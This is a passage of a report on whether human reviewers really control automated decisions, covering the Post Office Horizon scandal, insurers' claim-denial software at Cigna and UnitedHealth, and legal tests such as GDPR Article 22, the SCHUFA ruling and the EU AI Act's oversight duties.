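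Allegheny County doesn't fit this pattern. Its workers needed a supervisor's approval to override a "mandatory" label, but they still overrode it about a third of the time. They had heard the call, could open the records and knew that the score didn't measure immediate danger. Good private information can evidently lead people to override a recommendation even when disagreeing is moderately hard. It also seems to make the overrides better, judging by the difference between allergy and kidney alerts. But more information doesn't guarantee better overrides, since the weaker bail judges had the same reports as the better ones and used them badly.

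Lack of time was one explanation for why the Polish clerks accepted nearly everything, but Ancker and her colleagues found that clinicians responded to the number of reminders and how often they repeated, not to how busy they were in general. Hiring more staff may therefore help little if each person still gets as many pointless alerts. Removing the alerts that people rightly dismiss could help more, provided somebody first checks which ones those are. The override rate is not enough to identify them, since in the outpatient records it would have put the kidney alerts on the list for removal.

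Feedback might correct reviewers' bad habits, but they rarely get much, and what they get is one-sided. A bail judge hears about the man she released who then attacked someone, but never learns which of the people she jailed would have gone to work and come back for trial. The weaker judges overreact to news of such attacks, which suggests that such feedback can make decisions worse. A doctor who overrides a kidney alert may never connect the override with the patient's illness weeks later, especially if another doctor treats the patient.

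An organisation can see patterns that its reviewers can't. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes that organisations watch for reviews that become shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. The approval rate alone would be a poor warning. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, and reviewers start catching 5 per cent of those instead of 17 per cent, the overall approval rate rises by about a hundredth of a percentage point.

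## Case reports: Post Office accounts and health insurance denials

Case reports follow one system closely enough to show who could have changed an outcome and why nobody did, which an override rate calculated from thousands of decisions doesn't reveal. Case reports can't show how common the problem is, because people mostly investigate and sue when something has gone badly wrong, not when a clerk spots a wrong figure and corrects it the same afternoon.

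The first case is an accounting system that made honest people in British post offices appear to have stolen money. The second is software that American health insurers use when deciding whether to pay for treatment. Courts have examined the accounting system in great detail, but most of the claims made about the insurers' software are still allegations.

### A thousand pounds short

In 2000 the Post Office, which the British state owns, introduced Horizon, a computer system run by Fujitsu, in all its branches. Subpostmasters, who run branches under contract, had to use Horizon for every Post Office transaction and for their accounts. When it showed that a branch was short of money, the Post Office held the subpostmaster responsible. Lloyd, in *Post Office scandal*, reports that around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted and that some went to prison. By 30 September 2026, 14,000 people had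 received more than £1.7 billion in compensation.

Horizon calculated how much cash and stock a branch should have, and the subpostmaster entered how much she actually had. The Post Office treated any shortfall as money she owed, so the figure pointed to one decision as strongly as any score or flag, even though Horizon made no recommendations in the modern sense.

The best evidence comes from two High Court judgments. *Judgment (No.3) "Common Issues"* (Fraser, 2019) ruled on the contracts of about 550 claimants, nearly all subpostmasters. Nine months later, *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019) ruled on the computer system, Horizon. Fraser found that the version in use until 2010 was "not remotely robust" and that until 2017 there was a material risk that Horizon had caused a branch's shortfall. The Post Office's own expert accepted that there was strong evidence of at least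 12 bugs with a lasting effect on branch accounts. The judgment didn't decide what had caused the shortfall in any claimant's branch.

Suppose a branch starts a four-week trading period with £10,000 in cash. Horizon records £40,000 coming in and £35,000 going out, so its balance is £15,000, but the subpostmaster counts £14,000. She may have miscounted or overpaid a customer, or an assistant may have stolen the money. But if Horizon recorded a £1,000 deposit twice, £14,000 is the right amount, and recounting the cash won't reveal the error.

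The subpostmaster had the first chance to object to a shortfall, but the screen had no button for disputing the figure. A Fujitsu witness agreed that the designers had left it out deliberately. As Fraser explained, she had to make up any shortfall under £150 with her own money. Above that, from 2005, she could pay at once or "settle centrally", which meant asking for time to pay, not referring the question to head office. She also had to complete her accounts using Horizon's figures before the branch could trade in the next period. A subpostmaster may therefore have "accepted" a shortfall only to keep the branch open.

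She could phone a helpline to dispute the figure, but Horizon kept no record of the dispute. Post Office staff could then change the outcome by sending her a transaction correction, an entry that adjusts the branch's accounts, if, for example, a bank's records showed one deposit where Horizon showed two. From 2006 they issued more than 100,000 of these corrections a year. A correction could cancel a false debt or create one, and staff needed an outside record to compare with Horizon's. If no bank or other company had a copy of the faulty entry, the comparison would probably miss the fault.

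If no correction came, Post Office managers could demand the £1,000, suspend her or end her contract. They could also decide that she owed nothing, but only if they doubted Horizon. According to Fraser's earlier judgment, the Post Office's position was that a subpostmaster had to pay for a shortfall unless she could prove it wasn't her responsibility.

The investigators and lawyers who decided whether to charge her were the next people who could have stopped the case. They also worked for the Post Office, which brought its own prosecutions, so the organisation that wanted the money also decided whether to prosecute her for taking it. After that, only a court could clear her. English courts presumed that a computer had been working properly unless someone produced evidence that it hadn't, and she couldn't open the records that held the best evidence. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions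 in 2021, and an Act of Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

Everyone after the subpostmaster in this chain had the formal power to reject the figure, but she couldn't, even though she was the person most likely to know that it was wrong.

### Three views of one branch

The subpostmaster, the Post Office and Fujitsu could each see different information about the same branch. The table is based on the findings in the Horizon Issues judgment.

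| | Subpostmaster | Post Office | Fujitsu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactions | Her own branch, for 42 days and later 60 | All branches, through its management systems | All branches |
| Record of the keys pressed in the branch | No | Only by asking Fujitsu | Yes |
| Diagnosis of software faults | No | Only by asking Fujitsu | Yes |
| Could add transactions from outside the branch | No | No | Yes |

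The subpostmaster could print her transactions on a till roll, but a Post Office witness used the size of the courtroom to show how long the roll for a single day at a busy branch would be. After 60 days she could no longer print them, so if a correction arrived three months after a sale, she could look up what had happened only if she had kept the paper.

The Post Office had far more data, but it had to rely on Fujitsu to tell it whether a bug had caused a shortfall. Fraser found that Fujitsu staff had sometimes debated whether to tell the Post Office or subpostmasters about a problem. One Fujitsu employee wrote in February 2006 that one fault had "been around for years" and affected several sites in most weeks.

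Fujitsu could also insert, change or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and an inserted transaction could look like her own work. A subpostmaster who denied making a transaction recorded under her name could therefore have been telling the truth. Staff used one of the most powerful types of access 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019. Logs from before July 2015 recorded only when users with this access logged on and off, and there were no logs before 2009. This doesn't show that Fujitsu staff falsified anyone's accounts, and support engineers had ordinary reasons to use the access.

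So the person who knew what had happened at the counter had no authority over the debt. The Post Office had that authority but relied mostly on its own management data. Fujitsu had the full record and the engineers who could interpret it, but it didn't decide who owed money. None of the three had effective control without help from the others.

That happened at a branch in Lepton in October 2012. A customer paid a telephone bill of £76.09, and the Post Office's management data recorded the subpostmaster as having reversed the payment. The Post Office sent him a correction for that amount and he paid it, but he denied reversing anything and hired a forensic accountant because he feared for his reputation. An engineer checked the audit data, the full record that Fujitsu kept, and found that the subpostmaster was right. Fraser pointed out that the Post Office would otherwise have kept money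 it wasn't entitled to.

Few people would hire an accountant over £76.09, so the case can't be used to estimate how many similar corrections other subpostmasters paid without disputing them. But it shows that the Post Office's usual data could be wrong about what someone had done, and that checking the full record could settle the matter.

The Post Office was also in the best position to notice patterns across branches. Lottery tickets went through a separate terminal, and for years no electronic link carried the sales into Horizon. In 2007 the Post Office issued about £22.8 million in corrections for lottery sales. It introduced an automatic link in 2012, and the total fell below £1 million that year. The link can't explain the whole drop, because corrections had already fallen to £4.5 million in 2011. Still, Fraser concluded that the link fixed a deficiency in the system, not carelessness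 by subpostmasters. A manager who saw only one branch's errors might well blame the person running it, but the Post Office could see the total for all branches, which was a good reason to suspect the design.

Senior managers also had chances to investigate. In July 2016 the chief executive, Paula Vennells, read an online article about an error that had affected the Dalmellington branch, and asked colleagues for a point-by-point report on it. One of them called for an urgent review, but later the same day he told the people involved to stand down. The Post Office had blacked out so much of the emails that Fraser couldn't tell why, and no witness explained it.

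### What it took to see the full record

The audit data included every key pressed in a branch, and Fraser called it the best evidence available of what had happened on Horizon. To get it, the Post Office had to send Fujitsu an *audit record query* (ARQ), a request for a branch's records from a stated period, originally no more than 31 days. Patterson (2023) described Fujitsu's 2005 procedure in *Third Corporate Statement of Fujitsu Services Limited*. An analyst found the archived files, rebuilt the branch's messages from them and exported the requested fields to a spreadsheet. The analyst then burned the spreadsheet onto a disc and sent it by post.

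The contract limited how many queries the Post Office could make without paying more. The early limits appear in emails filed with Fujitsu Services' *Service Description for Implementation and maintenance of security policy and procedures* (2003). In January 2003 Tony Marsh, head of the Post Office's security team, complained that a new contract had cut the limit from 500 queries a year to 330 without anyone consulting his team. One of his colleagues understood the reason to be that the Post Office shouldn't pay for queries it might not use.

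By the end of July 2004 the security team had made 310 queries, which left 20 for the rest of the year. Tony Utting, who worked on investigations, wrote that the team was "avoiding asking for it wherever possible" to save its remaining queries. Graham Ward, who handled the requests, said he hadn't had to turn many away, but colleagues who knew about the restrictions didn't bother to ask. The effect of a query limit is generally hard to judge for this reason. A log of refused requests would have captured little of the effect here, because people had already learned not to make them.

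The Post Office then asked to raise the limit to 720 queries or 15,000 days of branch records a year, whichever came first, from September 2004. The extra 390 queries would cost £170,000 a year, or about £436 each. The Post Office had more than 11,000 branches in 2019, and across that many branches, 15,000 days a year would be less than a day and a half each. Nobody could have used these queries to check the accounts of the whole network, though most branches didn't need an investigation.

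Burges Salmon and Fieldfisher's *Process of Making ARQ Request to Fujitsu* (2024), a letter from the Post Office's lawyers to the public inquiry into the scandal, gives the terms as of October 2024. The basic price still included 720 queries in any 12 months, as it had twenty years earlier, and each extra query cost £225, however long the period it covered. Fujitsu usually took two to six weeks to answer. The Post Office could see the latest 12 months of data directly but had to make a query for anything older. It typically exceeded its allowance, largely because staff needed old records to assess compensation claims. Fujitsu later refunded the charges for extra queries made between July 2020 and December 2023, and said it would stop charging for extra queries connected with the main compensation scheme for shortfalls.

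The limit on queries can't fully explain why the Post Office failed to consult the audit data in serious disputes, since it could buy more. At the 2024 price, another 1,000 queries would have cost £225,000. Fraser saw documents suggesting that the charges may have discouraged some requests, but he didn't accept cost as an excuse for failing to consult the data in a serious dispute.

The security team also wanted the data mainly to investigate suspected crimes. In 2004 Utting complained that investigators were finding it harder to pursue criminal cases without audit data, and that defence teams had noticed. More queries might have cleared some subpostmasters, but they might also have led to more prosecutions by people who already assumed the money was missing.

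Lee Castleton, who ran the Marine Drive branch, lost in court in 2007 even though the Post Office had obtained his branch's data. The Post Office had sued him over a shortfall. In October and November 2005 it asked Fujitsu for the branch's records for January to March 2004 and for an analysis of helpdesk calls that might point to a fault. Fujitsu supplied the data that November.

Audit data can need expert interpretation. The question at Lepton was which keys the subpostmaster had pressed, and the record could show that directly. If the software mishandled a correctly entered transaction, an engineer who knew about the bug might have to interpret the record. Patterson, a director of Fujitsu, told the inquiry that the company couldn't confirm that ARQ data alone was enough for a postmaster to work out whether Horizon had operated correctly.

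The data Fujitsu supplied could also be incomplete. In 2004 it found gaps in the data for two branches, Forest Gate and Urmston. For one Forest Gate request, the extraction had exceeded a storage limit and the server had dropped part of the data at random. Fujitsu then checked its earlier responses to data requests in cases that had gone to prosecution and found incomplete logs for another four branches. One of those cases had already ended in a successful prosecution.

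Fujitsu also deleted old audit data from the archive. Until January 2004 it kept the data for only 18 months, and after that for seven years. It stopped deleting old records in 2014. By the time the inquiry asked for the original data from Castleton's branch, the archive no longer had it. Fujitsu found a disc that covered three weeks in March and April 2004, but it did not cover the February day the inquiry was asking about.

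The Post Office's trust in Horizon probably did more harm than the quota. A manager who thinks a shortfall proves that money is missing has little reason to spend £436 on checking, and may not recognise an error when the data arrives. This resembles automation bias, but it also had causes outside the manager's mind. Under the Post Office's reading of the contract, the subpostmaster was responsible for a shortfall unless she proved otherwise. Horizon had no place to record a dispute, and Fujitsu didn't always pass on what it knew.

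### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The report was based partly on internal documents.

The doctors used a system called PxDx, which checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which Cigna covers the procedure. If it isn't, the claim goes to a doctor for refusal. According to ProPublica, doctors could sign off refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said that signing off 50 claims took about ten seconds.

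At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours. At 90 seconds each, which is a short time for reading a medical file, they would have taken 7,500 hours. If the 1.2-second figure is right, the doctors can't have been checking whether each patient had an unusual reason for the test or treatment.

Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple sorting tool, not artificial intelligence, and helped to pay doctors faster for common, low-cost procedures. It also said the review never stopped anyone from getting care because it happened after treatment. That last point is fair, though a patient can still have to pay the bill.

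The review time also doesn't show that the refusals were wrong. If a policy covers a vitamin test for some diagnoses and not others, software can apply that rule correctly, and a doctor who read the whole file might often reach the same answer. But the doctor's role is to catch cases where the code on the form is wrong or the patient needs the test for a reason the policy doesn't list, and a doctor who signs without opening the file can't catch them. Patients sued Cigna over PxDx in California later in 2023. ProPublica's figures come from its own reporting, not from a court's findings.

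### UnitedHealth and the predicted discharge date

UnitedHealth, another American insurer, faces a lawsuit over a program called nH Predict. The program estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing facility while recovering from a broken hip. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses it for patients on Medicare Advantage plans, which are government-funded private insurance plans, mainly for people over 65.

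The estate of Gene Lokken, a patient, and other plaintiffs sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used nH Predict instead of doctors' decisions to refuse care that their policies covered. They also allege that naviHealth disciplined staff who departed from the program's predictions.

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides what it will pay for. It has described the program as a guide that helps patients' families and carers plan, and says its coverage decisions follow Medicare's rules and the terms of each plan. In court, it called the plaintiffs' view of how it uses the program a "faulty premise". The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), by Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins, left that dispute to be decided at a later stage.

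Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law blocked several of the plaintiffs' claims, but he let them argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts and its duty of good faith. These claims survived because the policy documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about insurance claims. The court may therefore have to decide whether doctors made those decisions.

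To answer that question, it would help to know what happened when a patient recovered more slowly than predicted, and what happened to the staff member who let that patient stay. A signature alone wouldn't settle it, and neither would a high rate of agreement between staff and the program, since the program may be good at predicting when patients can go home.

In March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents, some of which might answer this. They cover how nH Predict works, whether UnitedHealth designed it to supplant doctors' decisions, and what the company's own AI review board said about it. They also include performance evaluations and pay records for the doctors and care coordinators who recommended care. The court didn't require UnitedHealth to produce the program's source code or the data and medical guidelines behind it. That probably matters less to the plaintiffs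 than it might seem, because the code can show how the program calculates a date but not whether an employee felt free to ignore it.

The order also mentions a Senate investigation from October 2024, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The court cited this to explain why older documents were relevant. It didn't rule that the program had caused the increase, and UnitedHealth may have changed its policies or staff in the same period.

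The lawsuit was still at an early stage in the summer of 2026. UnitedHealth told the court it needed more time to collect nearly nine years of records, and InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reports that it got an extra month. In May, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence on whether the case should go ahead as a class action, on behalf of everyone in the same position.

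By August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence. The plaintiffs want compensation partly for having overpaid for their insurance, and UnitedHealth wants to argue that they can't challenge prices set under government regulation. In *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the plaintiffs object that UnitedHealth could have raised this defence months earlier. A trial is some way off, since even the original timetable, in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2025), allowed the parties to question each other's trial experts until April 2027.

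### Why reversals on appeal don't give an error rate

The plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth lawsuit allege that more than 90 per cent of the refusals that patients appealed were reversed, which is the most quoted number in the case. They also allege that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. If that is right, we can infer very little about refusals in general from the reversal rate, although people often repeat it as if nH Predict were wrong nine times out of ten.

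If patients appeal 0.2 per cent of 100,000 refusals and 90 per cent of the appeals succeed, 200 refusals are reviewed and 180 turn out to be wrong. Nobody has reviewed the other 99,800, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18 per cent, if all of those were right, to 99.98 per cent, if all were wrong. This is the same selective-labels problem as in the bail courts, but more extreme.

The people who appeal are unlikely to be typical. A family is more likely to appeal if the refusal looks clearly wrong, a doctor encourages them, or they have a relative who can spend days on the phone. The first two factors would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate among all refusals. But some patients with the strongest cases may be too ill to appeal, or may have gone home because they couldn't afford to stay while they waited.

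A reversal also doesn't always mean that the first decision was unreasonable. The patient's doctor may send a new letter or test result with the appeal, giving the second reviewer evidence that the first didn't have. An insurer might also give way because fighting a small claim costs more than paying it. Appeals can't reveal when an insurer has paid for care that a patient doesn't need, since patients don't appeal approvals.

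Successful appeals are still worth investigating. If 180 families got refusals overturned, something went wrong in many of those cases, and the files could show whether the reviewers ignored a doctor's notes or never received them. To find the error rate for all refusals, independent doctors would have to review a random sample of them.

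## What the law counts as a human decision

Courts in the European Union, like the court in the UnitedHealth case, may have to decide whether a person really made a decision, but they would do so under a general law that covers loans, jobs and benefits. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

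A company may still decide automatically if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if a law allows it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person contest the decision, give her side and ask for a human to step in.

These rights apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a person takes part in the decision, the applicant may lose the protection of Article 22. Companies therefore have a reason to include a human reviewer, even one who never changes a decision.

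### A score that was already a decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, is the leading judgment on Article 22 from the EU's Court of Justice. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after getting negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA compares people with others who have similar characteristics and gives lenders a score, such as the probability that someone will repay a loan.

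OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to erase data she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it calculates scores, but refused to reveal which facts it had used and how much each counted, because it considered this a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA, so OQ went to court in Wiesbaden. The court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

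The CJEU held that calculating a credit score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, the decision is solely automated, and it affects the person significantly. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the CJEU read the word broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation. SCHUFA calculated the score automatically, which met the second condition. The third was met because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score was too low.

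The CJEU was also worried about a gap in the law. People subject to an automated decision have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score to OQ, and the bank generally couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The ruling still allows credit scores, but SCHUFA needs one of the exceptions in Article 22 for scores that lenders rely on this heavily, whether or not anyone complains. Michalsons reports that the case went back to the Wiesbaden court, which was to decide whether German law provides such an exception. The judges there already had serious doubts, because the German provision regulates how companies use scores, not how agencies produce them.

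The CJEU didn't set a threshold for "strongly". Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the court's conclusion rests on a factual finding about what banks do with low scores. The ruling probably applies to a bank that refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores, but it's unclear whether it applies to one that refuses 60.

A refusal rate is also a poor guide to who is deciding, for the same reason as an agreement rate. One bank's loan officers might read every file and refuse 97 of 100 low-scoring applicants because their incomes are too small. Officers at another bank might refuse 97 without reading any files. The second bank draws strongly on the score, while the first might have made the same decisions without it. A third bank could lower its refusal rate to 70% by approving 30 of the 100 at random, which would involve no judgement. To tell these banks apart, a court would need evidence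 about how the officers work or what they would decide without the score.

It is also unclear how far the ruling applies when one company both calculates the score and makes the decision. An applicant can then ask that company for an explanation, which weakens the argument about a gap in the law, but the broad meaning of "decision" would still apply.

### When a reviewer counts

In SCHUFA, the CJEU treated the score itself as the decision, so it didn't have to say how much a human reviewer must do for a decision to count as her own. In guidelines adopted in 2018, European data protection regulators had said that companies can't escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that routinely applying the computer's results without influencing them doesn't count as involvement. They said the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the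 relevant data.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in April 2023. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud, and said that its employees had reviewed the cases. The court found that Uber hadn't shown that the employees' involvement was much more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied. The burden of proof was on Uber, which matters because the drivers couldn't have known how long anyone had looked at their files.

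In February 2025, the CJEU strengthened the right to an explanation in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract for 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the agency had actually used her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the agency claims a trade secret, it has to show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see. An explanation could help her find an error that a reviewer at the phone company couldn't, such as a bill recorded as unpaid that she knows she paid.

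Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies automate a decision they need for a contract even if a person could have made it. In an interview with Vorniceanu (2026), *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi) objected that a company could then justify automation simply because its business model depends on it. Many lenders would presumably reply that they can't offer a loan in two minutes if a clerk has to read every application.

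The national governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, have shifted their position on Article 22. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early Council text that appeared to drop the changes to the article. A May 2026 draft (Council of the European Union, 2026) kept the wording of a right not to be subject to automated decisions, but appeared to let companies automate decisions that a person could make. Under that draft, companies should use the least intrusive automated method when several work equally well.

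The governments agreed a position on the whole package on 21 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times reports in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* that the governments can't begin negotiating with the European Parliament until it has agreed its own position. Article 22 therefore still applies in its original form.

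Some EU rules already cover more than decisions made "solely" by automated systems. The Platform Work Directive, which covers people who work through apps, such as delivery riders, provides for human review of decisions "taken or supported by" automated systems (Ponce Del Castillo, 2026, *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards*). A rider therefore doesn't have to prove that the reviewer simply approved whatever the system recommended. The directive also protects the people who oversee the software from dismissal or discipline for doing that job. This protection would matter at a company like naviHealth if the plaintiffs are right that it punished staff for departing from the program's predictions.

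### What the AI Act expects of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead requires companies that make "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include software for judging creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and deciding who gets public benefits. The article lists five things that the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

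The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results. A loan officer might need to know that the software has seen few self-employed applicants and often misjudges them. Monitoring is harder, since few participants in the heart-sound experiment mentioned unprompted that the AI had got worse.

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, which it mentions by name. This is the weakest of the five requirements, because awareness doesn't reliably change what people do, as the trained doctors in Pakistan showed.

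Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly. A worker on the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, for example, had to know that a high score didn't mean a child was in danger that evening. Correct interpretation can depend on design as well as training, since "high risk" is easy to misunderstand if the screen doesn't specify the risk.

The overseer must be free to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. This requirement comes closest to what this report calls formal control. It would rule out a screen whose only button is "accept". It would also seem to rule out a rule like Spain's, which lets police officers raise a computed risk level but not lower it. However, the requirement applies only as far as is appropriate and proportionate, so the Spanish police might be able to defend their rule.

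Finally, overseers must be able to intervene or stop the system safely, with a stop button or something similar. Stopping matters most for machines that act on their own, but a bank may also need to switch off a scoring program that has started to refuse everyone from one town. A loan officer who sees only her own cases is unlikely to notice that, but someone who sees all the cases might. Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight needs people at that level as well as reviewers of single outputs.

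For systems that identify people from a distance, such as by their faces in a crowd, the law also generally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Skitka's pairs of students did no better than students working alone, but the pairs watched the instruments together. Two people who check separately might do better.

Article 14 mainly concerns how the maker designs the system. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but doesn't mention time. One could argue that an officer with 300 files a day lacks the necessary support, or that nobody can effectively oversee a system at that speed, but no court has decided this yet.

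The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision. According to the trade association Leaseurope, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records that the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026.

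The amendments also soften a more general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now have to take measures to support that understanding. The stated reason is that a strict duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened small firms in particular. Article 26 still requires competent and trained overseers for high-risk systems, so the change matters most for reviewers who use other systems.

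### Other tests, in Britain and the United States

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since changed its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Companies may now make most such decisions if they tell the people affected, let them respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. Stricter rules still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

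The Act doesn't fully define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can add detail through regulations. In its guidance, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, expects reviewers to have real influence, weigh the recommendation against all the available data and consider other factors. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they assessed its outputs, their involvement may not count as meaningful. This approach is sensible because reviewers need evidence that they did the work, rather than a minimum number of overrides.

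Under the British test, as under "solely" in the EU, an ineffective reviewer could leave an applicant worse off than no reviewer. She gets the safeguards if the bank has no reviewer, but can lose them if it has one whose involvement counts as meaningful, even if that reviewer misses nearly every error. The EU's AI Act partly avoids this by giving people a right to an explanation of many decisions based on high-risk systems, including decisions made by a person.

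In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some software that gives recommendations to health professionals from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify, even if it gives a full explanation for each recommendation.

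For this purpose, the FDA recommends in guidance revised in January 2026 that developers describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data they developed it on and how it performed in validation. They should also point out missing information about the patient. Software for urgent decisions falls outside the exemption, partly because a hurried doctor has too little time to consider anything beyond its recommendation. Under the revised guidance, the FDA no longer intends to enforce its device rules on software that proposes a single option, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

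This test covers whether the software gives doctors enough information and time to review its advice, not whether they do review it. A drug alert could give its reasons in full, and the doctor could still dismiss it in a second. The FDA also has less to examine once software qualifies, so a developer can avoid the agency's review because a doctor could, in theory, review the advice herself. The exemption would make sense if doctors usually reviewed the advice.

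American states have passed laws specifically about insurance denials. Under Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, an insurer's medical director must individually review a denial based on medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and can't rely solely on recommendations from any other source. Signing off denials in batches, as ProPublica described at Cigna, would be hard to reconcile with individual review. But the law sets no minimum review time, and a director who clicked quickly through the same files one at a time would be harder to catch.

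California's SB 1120, in force since 2025, gives more detail. Only a licensed professional may deny care as medically unnecessary, and they must first consider the patient's history and circumstances. The software can't base its output solely on data about groups of patients, and insurers must periodically review its performance. Texas forbids using automated systems to make such denials "wholly or partly", which sounds stricter than either, but how strict it is depends largely on when software that informs a doctor counts as having partly made her decision. Federal law largely overrides state insurance rules for Medicare Advantage plans, so none of these laws is likely to settle the dispute over nH Predict.

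The table compares what the main tests expressly require. "Proof" means evidence that reviewers catch wrong recommendations.

| Test | Authority to disagree | Information | Time | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines | Yes | All relevant data | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes | The system's limits and how to interpret its output | No | No |
| UK law, with ICO guidance | Yes | All available data | Not in the Act | Only that reviewers assess the outputs |
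| US exemption for medical software | Taken for granted | The basis of each recommendation | Excludes urgent decisions | No |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Yes | Not specified | No | No |
| California SB 1120 | Yes | The patient's history and circumstances | No | Only reviews of the software |

Authority is the easiest to require because an organisation can grant it in a job description. Giving reviewers enough time costs money, and requiring proof that their oversight works could reveal that it doesn't. The Polish clerks had the authority to change a profile and had the person concerned in front of them, so their scheme might have passed several of these tests on paper.

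### Rules that make a poor tool acceptable

Green thinks human oversight policies can do harm as well as fail. Of the 41 he surveyed, 20 restrict only decisions that are "solely" automated. The others either stress that staff have discretion or require "meaningful" human input.

In his argument about legitimacy, governments want algorithms because they expect them to be accurate and consistent. People object because some algorithms are biased or often wrong, and because officials should respond to a person's own circumstances. A human reviewer appears to answer both objections, so the agency can adopt the tool without fixing it or asking whether it suits the decision. If the reviewer can't do what the rules require, the objections still hold, but the rules have made them harder to press.

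For example, critics might object that a benefits agency's fraud software wrongly flags people with irregular incomes. The agency promises that an official will check every flag, and the protests die down. If the official can't see the income records, her checks change very little, and with the protests over, the agency has less reason to repair the software.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), an issue of the EU data protection supervisor's bulletin TechDispatch, lists twelve mistaken assumptions behind such promises. They concern the technology, the people, and how the two interact. One is that a system will hand unusual cases to a person. The system may fail to detect those cases, like the fraudulent claims that an insurer's software never flagged.

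Several of the assumptions also appear in the legal tests. Organisations assume that human supervision means there is no automated decision, and a company might prefer to read "solely" that way. They assume that operators have the authority to decide and a way to override the system. They expect explanations to improve oversight, although written reasons mostly failed to make people more accurate in the experiments described earlier. They also assume that operators know what to do, are able to do it and have what the bulletin calls "fitting intentions". The assumption about intentions is risky, because the professionals who chose between job applicants in Italy and Germany were still influenced by their own preferences when they had a fair AI.

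TechDispatch offers no legal interpretation, but it defines "meaningful" oversight more strictly than the laws do. Oversight is meaningful if it improves the quality of the system's decisions. A reviewer who introduces as many errors as she corrects would not meet this definition, even though she might pass a test of authority and information. TechDispatch recommends measures such as sufficient time for review, audits, sampling and feedback from the people affected.

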